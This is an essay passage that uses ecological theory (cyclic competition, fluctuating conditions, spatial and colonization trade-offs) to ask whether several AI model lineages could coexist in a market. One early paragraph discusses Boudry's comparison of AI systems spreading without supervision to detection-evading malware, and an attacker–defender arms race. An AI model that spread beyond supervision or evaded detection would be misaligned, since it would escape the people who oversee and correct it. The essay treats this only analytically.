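An attacker who exploits a flaw common to most language models is like the virus that infects both strains. Smaller developers might suffer most from such attacks, because security, like training, has fixed costs. A leader can spread these over more customers and so afford better defence. *Antagonistic Mobile Genetic Elements Can Counteract Each Other's Effects on Microbial Community Composition* notes a similar effect in bacteria, where phages can reduce diversity if the dominant types are less susceptible.

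A leader's better defence can also make a smaller lineage the more attractive target. Suppose a leader has 80 per cent of a million users and a rival has 20 per cent. If an attack succeeds against 1 per cent of the leader's users and 5 per cent of the rival's, it yields 8,000 victims from the leader and 10,000 from the rival. A criminal who can attack only one would choose the rival, even though it has a quarter as many users.

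Fast patching raises the size that a lineage can reach before attackers limit it. In Thingstad's formula, an attack that stops working is like a virus that decays. If the developer closes flaws in one day instead of seven, the decay rate m rises sevenfold, and so does the size limit B*. The comparison is loose, since attackers do not multiply in strict proportion to their victims, and some pursue a particular target whether or not it is common.

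*Understanding Bacteriophage Specificity in Natural Microbial Communities* points out that a rare type benefits only if it has time to increase before a virus adapts to it. A small AI lineage has that time if attackers need months to adapt their tools. If AI systems let attackers do this within hours, rarity would protect the lineage much less.

Boudry compares AI systems that spread without supervision to computer viruses. Some malware changes its own code to avoid detection, but defenders have always caught up before it infected every computer. He expects a similar arms race with runaway AI, in which neither side wins permanently. This is reasonable if defenders can adapt as quickly as attackers, but decades of malware written by people are limited evidence about systems that could improve their own attacks.

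A stalemate between attackers and defenders would not necessarily preserve many lineages among the systems under attack. Windows has been a favourite target of malware for decades, yet it is still the most widely used desktop operating system.

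## Can rock-paper-scissors competition preserve several lineages?

Rivals can also limit one another without any outside enemy. If lineage A displaces B, B displaces C and C displaces A, none of them is best overall, as in rock-paper-scissors. Ecologists call this *intransitive competition*. It can preserve variety, because any lineage that becomes common creates an opening for the one that beats it, but it can just as easily end with one survivor.

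### When the cycle settles and when it widens

In 1975 Robert May and Warren Leonard extended the Lotka–Volterra equations to three competitors ranked in a circle. With A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the growth rates per member are

growth rate of A = 1 − A − βB − αC

growth rate of B = 1 − B − βC − αA

growth rate of C = 1 − C − βA − αB

Each lineage would level off at a size of 1 on its own. Each does harm α, which is above 1, to the lineage it beats, and harm β, which is between 0 and 1, to the lineage that beats it. In a market full of A, a few copies of B would dwindle and a few copies of C would multiply. No two of the lineages can coexist without the third.

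*Seasonal Forcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Dynamics* (Sorin, Zaks and Nepomnyashchy, 2026) describes how the outcome for all three lineages depends on α + β. If the sum is less than 2, they settle at the same size, 1/(1 + α + β). If it is more than 2, they take turns at dominance, and each turn lasts longer than the one before and pushes the other lineages closer to zero. If it is exactly 2, the cycle keeps its initial size.

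While A dominates, C grows at a rate of 1 − β and B shrinks at a rate of α − 1. If B shrinks faster than C grows, which happens exactly when α + β is more than 2, B will be rarer when C takes over than C was when A took over. B then takes longer to become common, which gives A more time to shrink.

The table shows approximate low points for α = 1.3, starting with a lineage that has fallen to 1 per cent of its full size.

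| β | α + β | Low points of successive lineages | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1%, 6%, 19% | settles at equal sizes |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 1%, 1%, 1% | repeats unchanged |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 1%, 0.1%, 0.003% | widens |

In the last case, if a dominant lineage has a million copies, the low points are 10,000 copies, then 1,000, then about 32, and then less than one. If an unhindered lineage grows at a rate of 1 per month, the first three spells of dominance last about 23, 35 and 52 months. An observer who saw each leader fall in turn over several years could wrongly conclude that the rotation would continue forever.

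May and Leonard called the endless widening biological "nonsense", because a population of less than one animal is extinct. In *Heteroclinic cycling and extinction in May-Leonard models with demographic stochasticity*, Barendregt and Thomas (2021) simulated the third case with populations of about 30 whole individuals. Two of the three species soon died out. When individuals could also die of causes other than competition, the last species eventually died out too.

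A third version of their model, based on nerve cells that control feeding in a sea slug, kept cycling. Inactive cells in this version occasionally switch on by themselves, so no group stays at zero. Something similar could happen with AI lineages, because a company that has kept a withdrawn model's weights can start running it again, and anyone can do the same with a published model. This would keep a cycle going only if the old model could still beat the current leader, which is unlikely if the leader has since improved.

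Real competitors are rarely as symmetrical as May and Leonard's. Sorin and colleagues also studied a case in which β is zero and one species grows at half the rate of the others. The three populations settle to steady levels if α is below 2.24, follow a stable cycle if it is between 2.24 and 2.38, and oscillate ever more widely if it is higher. A lasting cycle therefore requires α to fall within a narrow range. Adding a competitor does not necessarily help. In a four-species model, *Effect of Parity in Cyclically Competing Communities* (2026) found that the species could not all coexist when competition between them was strong.

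### Bacteria on plates and in flasks

Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested cyclic competition in 2002 with three strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. One strain made a toxin, one was sensitive to it and one was resistant. The toxin producer killed the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one, because the changes that keep the toxin out also reduce nutrient uptake. The resistant strain outgrew the toxin producer, because carrying the toxin genes slows growth.

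The researchers grew the three strains together in shaken flasks and on plates. Each day they moved a sample to fresh food. For one set of plates, they pressed the old plate onto velvet and a new plate onto the same velvet, which preserved the pattern of patches. For another set, they pressed the old plate down several times at different angles, which mixed the strains.

All three strains remained abundant on the undisturbed plates for the whole week, about 66 generations. Patches of the toxin producer advanced into patches of the sensitive strain, while the resistant strain advanced into patches of the toxin producer. In the flasks and on the mixed plates, only the resistant strain remained at detectable levels. The researchers' simulation of a mixed population suggests that the toxin producer quickly eliminated the sensitive strain, the only one that could beat the resistant strain, and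 that the resistant strain then displaced the toxin producer.

The two sets of plates differed in little besides mixing, so the contrast between them is strong evidence that mixing caused the loss. But a week is a short test of persistence. Kerr and colleagues stopped then because many sensitive bacteria had mutated into resistant ones, which changes the competition. In their simulations, all three strains lasted far longer over a considerable range of fitness penalties for resistance and toxin production, but not when either penalty was too large or too small.

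Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, studied how much individuals can move before three competing species stop coexisting. They simulated the species on a grid, where individuals killed, reproduced or swapped places with their neighbours. When movement was slow, the species coexisted in rotating spirals. Faster movement made the spirals larger, with their width growing as the square root of mobility. Once the spirals no longer fitted on the grid, one species, determined by chance, took over.

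The change came when an individual explored about 0.045 per cent of the grid in one generation, or about 18 squares of a 200-by-200 grid. For bacteria on a typical Petri dish, Reichenbach and colleagues put the threshold at about 500 square micrometres a second, and noted that *E. coli* can explore more than 1,000 in very soft gel.

A company can offer a new AI model to customers in most countries on the day of its release, so for most purposes the market for AI models is more like the shaken flask than the undisturbed plate.

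### How common are cycles in nature?

*Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems*, a 2024 review, describes rock-paper-scissors relations as common among bacteria because many bacteria make or resist antibiotics. It also cites reports of such relations on coral reefs and among lizards. In the best-known lizard case, which Barendregt and Thomas summarize, aggressive orange males beat less aggressive blue males, yellow "sneakers" steal mates from the orange males, and blue males keep the sneakers away.

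*Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities* describes several experimental communities whose species persisted together even though some could not coexist as pairs. In these communities, only 0 to 0.3 per cent of the possible groups of three species formed a rock-paper-scissors cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected if a coin toss decided every contest. The paper cites other communities in which cycles do appear to be common, but in its own simulations cycles became rarer as the number of species grew.

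Experiments on particular groups of bacteria have also found few cycles. *Transitive interactions among rhizobia determine their symbiotic fitness* reports a clear ranking among strains of bacteria that live in the roots of legumes, and the ranking held in mixtures of six or eight strains. *Inhibitory interactions promote frequent bistability among competing bacteria* tested 18 strains of *Streptomyces*, soil bacteria known for making antibiotics. In most pairs, neither strain could invade when the other was common, so chemical inhibition mainly produced priority effects, in which the strain that establishes first keeps the other out.

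Evidence for plants comes partly from models. *Plant-soil feedbacks promote coexistence and resilience in multi-species communities* describes one in which plants change the soil in ways that affect their competitors, and partial cycles help several species coexist. Some of these communities depend on a keystone competitor, whose loss can cause other species to die out. The model shows what cycles could do among plants, but not how often they occur.

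Cycles can also be temporary. *Higher-Order Interactions Can Promote Coexistence by Rewiring Intransitivities Into Competitive Networks* analysed ants in a coffee-growing area, where the presence of other species can reverse the result of a contest between two. As this effect grew stronger, three interlocking cycles appeared among four kinds of ant. When it grew stronger still, a simple ranking with one kind at the top replaced the cycles.

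### Games that look like spinning tops

Cycles first became a practical problem for AI researchers when they trained programs to play games. In *self-play*, a program trains by playing against itself. If it learns only to beat its latest version, it may go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without becoming any stronger.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the strategies in games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and width represents the number of strategies of similar strength that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to nearly everything, wide in the middle, and narrow again near the best play.

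They first proved that long cycles must exist in many games. Suppose players can exchange some information through their moves before either has lost the chance to win. Each strategy could use its opening moves to announce a code number, look up in a shared table which number should win, and then play to win or lose accordingly. The table can contain any pattern, including a cycle through every code number. For Go, this gives a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. But these strategies often lose on purpose, so the proof reveals little about how serious players fare against one another.

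The experimental evidence is more relevant. Czarnecki and colleagues analysed nine games, in most cases using about 1,000 programs that searched ahead to different depths, including some that tried to lose. All nine had the spinning-top shape. In later studies of games between people, *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in chess, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the most cycles in the middle of the skill range.

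Some games invented for theoretical study behave differently. In Blotto, each player divides a fixed number of soldiers among several battlefields. The player with more soldiers on a battlefield wins it, and the player who wins more battlefields wins the game. With six soldiers and three battlefields, 3–3–0 beats 2–2–2, 4–1–1 beats 3–3–0, and 2–2–2 beats 4–1–1. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the cyclic groups in Blotto kept growing at higher levels of play.

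AlphaStar, the program that DeepMind trained in 2019 to play StarCraft II, dealt with cycles by training in a league. New versions played against a collection of earlier ones and against "exploiters", programs trained to find the main players' weaknesses. Czarnecki and colleagues tested the general idea by repeatedly replacing the oldest strategy in a group with one that beat the group on average. Small groups kept cycling. Large enough groups nearly always reached the strongest strategies, though in one purely cyclic game no size was enough.

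These results date from 2019 and 2020 and concern programs that each play one game. More recent work uses language models to write the competing programs, including, in 2025, programs for a game of pursuit and for checkers.

### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen*, named after Van Valen's idea, is the fullest such experiment. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues at MIT and the company Sakana AI published it in January 2026. They had a language model write programs, called warriors, for the game Core War. The warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, and each tries to make the others crash, usually by getting them to run an instruction that ends the program. Some scatter such instructions through the memory, some copy themselves widely, and some search for an enemy before attacking.

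In each round, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, wrote and altered warriors. The researchers sorted the warriors by how much memory they used and how many parallel processes they started, and kept the best of each type to avoid settling too early on one approach.

The first experiment was a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. Warriors the model wrote without selection beat 1.7 per cent of the human ones on average. After selection, the evolved warriors together beat or tied with 283 of the 294, or 96.3 per cent. But they were specialists, and each beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent on average.

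The second experiment ran for many rounds, starting separately from each of 96 human-written warriors. Each new warrior fought its predecessors, and the winner joined them. Kumar and colleagues then tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors. Later winners beat or tied with more of these, and a single warrior from the experiments beat 80 per cent of them. Winners from different starting points also came to perform more alike against the same opponents, although their code remained as varied as before.

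The convergence was weak. It appeared only in averages over many runs, and the trend implies that complete convergence would take an exponentially growing number of rounds.

The researchers also counted cycles, meaning groups of three warriors in which each beat one of the others and lost to the other. Making new warriors face up to ten earlier winners, instead of only the previous one, reduced the number of cycles by 77 per cent. A warrior that has to beat all three members of a cycle gains little from a strategy that beats only one of them.

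The convergence is limited evidence about coexistence because the training method was designed to discourage cycles. Many cycles appeared when warriors faced only the previous winner, so their scarcity under the full method does not show that they would be scarce among programs evolving freely. Each run also produced a single line of winners, and earlier winners never changed in response to later ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve at the same time, which would test more directly whether several lineages can last.

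### Would cycles among general-purpose models last?

Three AI models could form a cycle without attacking one another. Suppose customers need equal amounts of writing, coding and translation. From best to worst, the models rank A, B, C at writing, B, C, A at coding and C, A, B at translation. A then beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

A leaderboard that gives each model a single rating would hide a cycle. On the usual Elo scale, if A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the ratings imply that A beats C about 76 per cent of the time. To find a cycle, researchers need results for each pair, with enough comparisons to rule out chance.

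Even if three models really do beat each other in a cycle, something else might keep them all in use. If customers choose a different model for each task, each model survives in its own niche. The cycle matters only if customers use one model for everything and keep switching to whichever beats their current one, so that A's users move to C, C's to B and B's to A.

Such a rotation would be fragile because models can change strategy. A strain of *E. coli* that makes toxin cannot deliberately become resistant, but a developer can train a model on the tasks at which it loses. One lineage can then acquire all three strengths and leave the cycle. A Digital Red Queen warrior similarly combined self-copying with scattering destructive instructions, two strategies that usually belong to different programs. Developers also compare new models with many rivals, which is more like training against a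 long history of opponents than against only the latest winner.

Cycles are therefore unlikely to preserve several general-purpose lineages for long. The spinning-top results also suggest that the strongest systems would have the fewest cycles, though those results concern games with fixed rules and may not apply to markets. Cycles are more plausible in contests that resemble Blotto, such as dividing a security budget among many possible targets when attackers can see the division and respond. Even there, one lineage could use all the strategies in turn, so a variety of strategies could last without several lineages.

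## Do changing conditions and physical separation preserve weaker competitors?

In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, the competitors change who leads. The conditions around them can also change, but most of the exclusion results described so far assume constant conditions. Gause gave his tubes the same ration every day, and a species' R* holds only for a given loss rate.

### The paradox of the plankton

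Tens of phytoplankton species can share a small volume of water, although they need nearly the same nutrients and those nutrients are very scarce, at least in summer. The exclusion principle predicts that only one species would survive. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, used this mismatch to ask which of the principle's assumptions fails.

Hutchinson compared the time one species needs to replace another with the time the environment takes to change. If replacement is much quicker, as with laboratory animals in controlled conditions, the stronger species wins before the environment changes. If it is much slower, as with birds and mammals that live for several years, the species compete through good and bad seasons, and the winner has to cope with all of them. He thought plankton fell in between, because algae that multiply over days or weeks are still displacing one another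 when the season changes.

He also saw that if changing conditions decide which species is ahead, some species should die out after a run of unfavorable conditions. Yet microfossils in the sediment of Linsley Pond show that the same diatoms lived there together for long periods. Never reaching equilibrium can explain why exclusion is delayed, but not why a species recovers after becoming rare.

The difference in growth rates between two AI lineages determines which case applies to them. If one gains 5 per cent on its rival each month, the takeover calculated earlier lasts nearly 16 years, and the market will change many times during those years. If one doubles relative to its rival every month, the takeover lasts little more than a year.

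### Why variation alone preserves nobody

Suppose the number of copies of lineage V multiplies by 1.5 in good years and 0.6 in bad ones, while lineage S multiplies by 1.1 and 0.9 in the same years. V has the higher average multiplier, 1.05 against 1.00. But over one good year and one bad one, V multiplies by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.90 and S by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. If each starts with 1,000 copies, V has about 350 left after ten pairs of years and S about 900.

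The outcome depends on the geometric mean of the two factors (the square root of their product), which is 0.949 for V and 0.995 for S. *Different photoperiodic responses in diapause induction*, a study of the water flea *Daphnia pulex*, gives the general rule that, without dormant stages, the genotype with the highest geometric mean growth rate takes over and the others die out.

Changing conditions can therefore change which lineage wins without letting a second one survive. For that, they have to help whichever lineage becomes rare.

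### The storage effect

Ecologists discovered one such mechanism, the *storage effect*, in a model of fish with long-lived adults and larvae that compete for vacant places. The same arithmetic applies when AI systems compete for customers on contracts.

Suppose two AI lineages share a fixed number of customers. Each year some contracts expire, and those customers choose again. Each lineage wins them in proportion to its existing customers multiplied by its current appeal. In odd years lineage 1 has four times the appeal of lineage 2, and in even years lineage 2 has three times the appeal of lineage 1. If a fraction d of contracts expires each year, a lineage that is rare multiplies its customers by

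1 − d + d × (its appeal ÷ its rival's appeal)

The table shows how lineage 2 fares when it is rare.

| Contracts expiring each year | Odd year | Even year | Both years together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 1.40 | 1.19 |

When every contract expires each year, lineage 2 loses a quarter of its customers every two years and dies out. When only a fifth expire each year, lineage 2 can lose at most a fifth of its customers in a bad year but still gains 40 per cent in a good one, so it recovers. Lineage 1 also recovers when rare, growing by about 39 per cent over two years, so both persist. If conditions did not alternate and lineage 1 were 15 per cent more appealing every year, its average advantage here, lineage 2 would shrink however long the contracts were.

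The effect has three requirements, all present in the example. The competitors must do well at different times, something must limit their losses at bad times, and a lineage must face the strongest competition when conditions suit it and it is common. A lineage with nearly the whole market gains almost nothing from a good year, because most of the customers it attracts were already its own. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) explains that good conditions for common species increase competition far more than good conditions for rare ones, because common species are more abundant.

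*Towards a heuristic understanding of the storage effect* (Johnson and Hastings, 2022) adds that good conditions must last until the crowding they cause sets in. This explains why annual plants can show the storage effect when good years make more seeds germinate, but not when good years make each plant produce more seeds. Extra germination crowds the plants that same year, while extra seeds crowd them a year later, when the weather has changed. A two-week chip shortage might likewise end before any AI customers had changed supplier.

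Despite its name, the storage effect does not require dormancy, which is only one way to limit losses. Johnson and Hastings note that the effect can arise without a long-lived stage or overlapping generations, and *The storage effect is not about bet-hedging or population stage-structure* (2022) makes the same point in its title.

### Relative nonlinearity

A second mechanism, *relative nonlinearity*, depends on a shared resource that rises and falls and on competitors responding to it along differently shaped curves.

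The frugal competitor A has an R* of 2.5 and the fast competitor B has an R* of 4.4, so A wins at a steady resource level. But if the resource fluctuates when A is common, so that its level is 100 for 22 per cent of the time and zero for the rest, A's growth averages zero. B gains more from the peaks, and its numbers grow by about 0.11 a day, so it can invade.

A and B both persist only if B, once common, evens out the supply. If B holds the resource near 4.4, A grows at 0.11 a day and can return. Each competitor then creates the conditions that favour the other. If the resource kept swinging between 100 and zero while B was common, A would die out.

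Something similar could happen if demand for AI work comes in surges. A cheap lineage that adds copies slowly leaves much of each surge unserved, and a faster but more expensive rival can take that work. If the rival serves the surges so quickly that unserved work stops piling up, the cheaper lineage regains the advantage. But a company could also run both kinds of model, or make the cheap one faster to deploy.

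### Testing fluctuations on water fleas and simulated foragers

In *The effect of environmental variation on stable coexistence of competitors*, Einum, Burton and colleagues (2026) tested how fluctuating temperatures affect competition between two species of water flea, *Daphnia magna* and *Daphnia pulex*. They stocked 46 jars with both species, kept some at 17°C, and moved the others every week between 14 and 20°C or between 10 and 24°C. They estimated the competition coefficients from weekly counts over about two months, then used them to estimate the niche overlap and the fitness ratio, which here measures the advantage of *D. pulex*.

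| Temperature | Niche overlap ρ | Fitness ratio | Upper limit 1/ρ | Estimates allowing coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.69 | 1.17 | 1.45 | 91% |
| 14–20°C | 0.43 | 1.69 | 2.33 | 97% |
| 10–24°C | 0.31 | 1.64 | 3.25 | 99.9% |

To account for measurement error, the last column gives the share of 500,000 random draws from the estimated coefficients that met the condition for coexistence.

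Fluctuations increased the stronger species' advantage, but they reduced the overlap enough to make up for it. The species could probably have coexisted in these jars anyway, since the best estimates allowed it even at a constant temperature, but fluctuations widened the margin. The weaker species did not become more abundant. *D. pulex* became less abundant, mainly because it limited itself more. The experiment is good evidence that fluctuations can favour coexistence, but it used one clone of each species and did not last long enough to show whether either would die out.

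Stevenson (2022), in *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, simulated two kinds of forager on a grid of 2,500 cells, where both ate the same regrowing food and stored any surplus. The kinds differed only in how readily they bred. In a constant summer, ten fast breeders introduced among a hundred slow ones eliminated the slow breeders in all ten runs, after an average of 654 generations.

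Stevenson then added winters in which no cell could hold enough food to keep a forager alive. The slow breeders entered winter with large reserves, while the fast breeders had little stored but recovered quickly in spring. The two could now coexist, but only within a narrow range of breeding rates and season lengths. Near the middle of that range, it took 310,000 generations on average for one kind to die out, though individual runs varied greatly by chance. In one run the fast breeders died out after 1,200 generations, and in another both kinds were still present after a million.

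The simulation also shows a limit of testing for coexistence by whether a competitor can grow when rare. Stevenson could not introduce slow breeders into an established population of fast breeders, because fast breeders on their own ate so much that a large population of them starved in the first winter. Fast breeders did better alongside slow ones. Alone, they eventually died out in all 110 runs where winters did not provide enough food.

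### The intermediate disturbance hypothesis

In 1978 the ecologist Joseph Connell proposed the *intermediate disturbance hypothesis* to explain the variety of trees in rainforests and corals on reefs. Without storms or fires, the strongest competitors take over, but when these are too frequent only quick colonizers survive, so diversity should peak in between.

In 2013 Jeremy Fox argued that ecologists should abandon the intermediate disturbance hypothesis, partly because disturbance need not weaken competition. Suppose one species grows by 30 per cent a month and another by 20 per cent, and storms kill a tenth of both each month. Their monthly growth factors fall from 1.30 and 1.20 to 1.17 and 1.08. The ratio between them is unchanged, so the first species replaces the second as quickly as before.

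Sheil and Burslem (2013), in *Defining and defending Connell's intermediate disturbance hypothesis*, accepted Fox's criticisms but said they applied to ideas other than Connell's. They argued that Connell was writing about organisms fixed in place, among which stronger competitors replace early colonizers. They also said that a study can find a peak in diversity only if it samples both sides of the peak, and that 46 per cent of the cases in one summary supported the hypothesis. Fox replied that researchers and textbooks use the term far more broadly, so keeping it could help the invalid ideas persist. Both sides agreed that a trade-off between competing and colonizing can produce a peak, although Fox noted that some models with this trade-off do not predict one.

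Mancuso, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Environmental fluctuations reshape an unexpected diversity-disturbance relationship in a microbial community*, grew soil bacteria for six days in small vessels and disturbed them by dilution, which washes cells out. When they diluted continuously, about half as many species survived at the intermediate rate as at the low or high one, the opposite of the peak Connell predicted. When they delivered the same average dilution in separate bursts, diversity rose and the dip disappeared.

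The researchers explain the dip with Monod growth curves. As with competitors A and B, the winner on each nutrient can change as dilution increases. Near that switch, two species may lose the differences that let them coexist. A model with Monod growth reproduced both the dip and the effect of bursts, while Lotka–Volterra equations reproduced neither. Six days is a short time for losses to show, but the experiment separates the amount of disturbance from how unevenly it occurs, which field studies usually combine.

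The effect of disturbance also depends on the food supply. *Disturbance–diversity relationships of microbial communities change based on growth substrate* reports that when bacteria grew on cellulose, diversity peaked at an intermediate frequency of one disturbance every three days. When they grew on glucose, which is easier to digest, diversity peaked at the highest frequency, once a day.

A peak in diversity at intermediate disturbance also doesn't mean that the species present will last. *Frequency of disturbance alters diversity, function, and underlying assembly mechanisms* found such a peak among bacteria and suggested that niche effects were weakest there, so chance kept the mixture even. If so, the community was drifting, and nothing would help a rare species recover. *Diversity is maintained by seasonal variation in species abundance* concludes that the intermediate disturbance hypothesis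 has little support, but that seasonal fluctuations maintain diversity in the natural community it studied. The evidence is better for conditions that favour different species in turn than for disturbance in general.

### Do AI lineages have seasons?

The same distinction applies to shocks in the AI market. A recession in which every lineage loses a tenth of its customers doesn't help the weaker ones, just as the storm that kills a tenth of both species doesn't help the weaker species. Changes in hardware supply could act more like seasons. A shortage of advanced chips favours small models and a glut favours large ones, so alternating shortages and gluts could preserve both if long contracts kept each in use while conditions favoured the other.

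Changes in rules can also be temporary. Italy's data-protection authority objected to ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and OpenAI withdrew the service there for about a month. Such an interruption gives rivals a chance to win customers, but it protects a weaker lineage only if interruptions recur and the lineage keeps some of the customers it wins.

New releases are different because the changes they bring rarely reverse. The storage effect depends on conditions that recur, and much of what changes in AI does not. Summer returns to a lake each year, but when a model sets a new standard for quality or price, that standard stays in place. If AI prices fall fivefold a year, which is the lower estimate, a lineage that waited two years for better conditions would find work of its quality selling for a twenty-fifth of the earlier price.

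### Archived weights as dormant seeds

Some organisms can survive for a long time as larvae or eggs. *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution* notes that sea lamprey larvae can stay buried in sediment for 4 to 19 years, and that scientists have revived eggs of aquatic crustaceans after several hundred. *Coexistence of Insect Species Competing for a Pulsed Resource* describes four competing species of acorn weevil whose larvae lie dormant underground, where very few die. An AI model can also be run again after a long period of disuse, as long as someone keeps a copy of its weights and the means to run them.

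GPT-4o is a documented case of revival. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, some because they preferred the older model's manner, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again, saying that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

Reviving a model can thus take days, while training a replacement takes months. But GPT-4o returned because a small group of customers wanted that particular model, not because market conditions had come to favour it again, and it did not regain its former share. One developer also made both models and decided to withdraw GPT-4o and then to restore it. Rival companies have less reason to revive each other's models.

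Archives also differ from seed banks in that they don't preserve the gains from a good year. A plant that has had a good year leaves many seeds, so its next generation starts with an advantage. An archive holds the same file whether the model once had a million users or ten. It can prevent a lineage from being lost by accident, but the lineage must start again from almost nothing and will spread only if it can grow when rare. In the contract example, customers who stayed through the bad years protected lineage 2, and an archive keeps no customers. A lineage that exists only as a stored file also can't detect or outbid a misbehaving rival.

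### How space changes the averages

Physical separation can protect a lineage that would be eliminated if conditions varied over time. Suppose that lineages V and S face the same good and bad conditions as before, but that these now occur at the same time in two different countries. Each lineage starts with half its copies in each country, and its operator redistributes them evenly every year. V now multiplies by the ordinary average of 1.5 and 0.6, which is 1.05, while S multiplies by 1.00. V therefore outgrows S, although it loses to S when the conditions alternate.

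If the copies stay where they are, V does even better, because its copies soon concentrate in the country that suits them, with about 99 per cent there after five years. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* calls this pattern *growth–density covariance* and lists it as a coexistence mechanism that occurs only in space.

The storage effect is also more likely to arise from differences between places than from changes over time. Johnson and Hastings explain that when places differ permanently, crowding always has time to adjust to local conditions. They quote Chesson's view that the spatial version "seems to be inevitable under realistic scenarios". For AI, a lasting difference between two countries' laws is therefore a more promising source of coexistence than a temporary ban in one of them.

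### Competing well or spreading fast

A weaker competitor can persist even if every place is the same, as long as it reaches empty places sooner. Levins and Culver proposed models of this *competition–colonization trade-off* in 1971, and Tilman extended the idea to many species in 1994.

Suppose that a landscape consists of many identical sites, each with room for one species. Species 1 is the better competitor and takes over any site it reaches, even if species 2 is already there. Species 2 can settle only in empty sites. If p₁ and p₂ are the fractions of sites they hold, c₁ and c₂ their colonization rates and m the rate at which sites become empty, then

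dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − p₁) − mp₁

dp₂/dt = c₂p₂(1 − p₁ − p₂) − mp₂ − c₁p₁p₂

Species 2 does not appear in the first equation because it cannot keep species 1 out of a site. With m = 0.1 and c₁ = 0.2, species 1 settles at 1 − m/c₁, or half the sites.

Half the sites are then open to a few members of species 2, so they colonize at a rate of 0.5c₂. They lose sites at a rate of 0.1 through ordinary losses and another 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to species 1. They increase only if 0.5c₂ exceeds 0.2, so c₂ must be above 0.4, twice the better competitor's rate. If c₂ is 0.6, species 2 settles at a sixth of the sites and a third stay empty.

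The loss rate has a surprising effect. The table keeps the colonization rates at 0.2 and 0.6.

| Loss rate m | Better competitor | Weaker competitor | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75% | 0 | 25% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| 0.15 | 25% | 42% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 58% | 42% |

Both species persist only when the loss rate is between about 0.07 and 0.2, which is the intermediate peak Connell expected. Above 0.2, the better competitor disappears even though it wins every direct contest, because it spreads too slowly to replace the sites it loses.

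In 1979, the ecologist Wayne Sousa reported a similar succession on boulders on the Southern California shore. Green algae and barnacles quickly settled on an overturned boulder, and red algae took over if nothing disturbed it again. In rows of tiny linked habitats on a chip, *E. coli* arrived first and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* displaced it, but *E. coli* survived by moving on to other habitats.

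The trade-off between competitive ability and colonization could apply to AI if the sites are customers. A lineage loses a site when a contract ends or a firm closes, and its colonization rate is how fast it reaches new customers. A large model may do better work but need specialized chips and a lengthy security review, while a small open-weight model runs on an ordinary laptop the day someone downloads it. The small model could last by reaching customers before the large one does.

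This protects the weaker lineage only while the better one spreads more slowly. In the example, the weaker lineage had to spread more than twice as fast. If the leading developer also has the largest sales force and a free version, its lineage is both better and faster to spread, so the weaker one loses this protection. The model also assumes that customers leave as soon as the better product arrives. If switching is expensive or difficult, a weaker lineage can keep customers it reached first.

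### Coexistence that depends on the grid

Some spatial models appear to refute the exclusion principle. Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2012), in *A mechanistic verification of the competitive exclusion principle*, simulated species on a hexagonal grid with a *cellular automaton*, a program that updates each cell using fixed rules and the states of its neighbours. All the species consumed the same resource in the same way, and when two tried to enter the same cell, the stronger one always won. Each individual could place offspring in at most a third of the surrounding cells.

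Those gaps let the species spread through one another without ever competing directly. In some runs, two, three or four species coexisted indefinitely. Kalmykov and Kalmykov concluded that exclusion is certain only if every individual of the weaker species always meets a stronger one and always loses.

This is a useful reminder that the usual proofs assume competitors meet, but it is weak evidence about nature. The result depended on where the first individuals were placed, and coexistence was possible only if the grid had an even number of cells along each side, a property no meadow or market has. Stevenson's simulation included chance in movement, breeding and feeding, so its narrow range of coexistence is less likely to be an accident of the layout, though it too shows only what could happen under its own rules.

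### What distance means for software

A published model can reach any connected country within hours, and the simulations of cyclic competition suggest that fast movement removes the protection of space. Distance in kilometres therefore matters little. The barriers are the things a copy needs when it arrives:

- **Chips** are physical and hard to replace, so export controls can slow a lineage's growth in a particular country.
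- **Permission** may depend on where a provider stores personal data. A hospital that must keep records in its own country cannot use a service hosted elsewhere, but it may be able to run a foreign open-weight model on its own machines.
- **Language** protects a local model only while general models handle that language badly.
- **Devices** separate models that run locally from those in data centres. But a developer can release a small version of its leading model and occupy both places.

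Use of AI systems differs widely between countries. Microsoft, which sells AI services and has invested in OpenAI, estimated in January 2026 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had about 89 per cent of the market in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. Its share was small in North America and most of Europe. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in those four countries, so restrictions on access probably explain much of the pattern.

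Microsoft estimated that use of DeepSeek was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, and gave the lack of a subscription fee as one reason. This resembles the competition–colonization case, in which a lineage gains by reaching people whom its rivals serve badly. These are one company's estimates for 2025, and they show where a lineage is common but not whether it would recover if it became rare.

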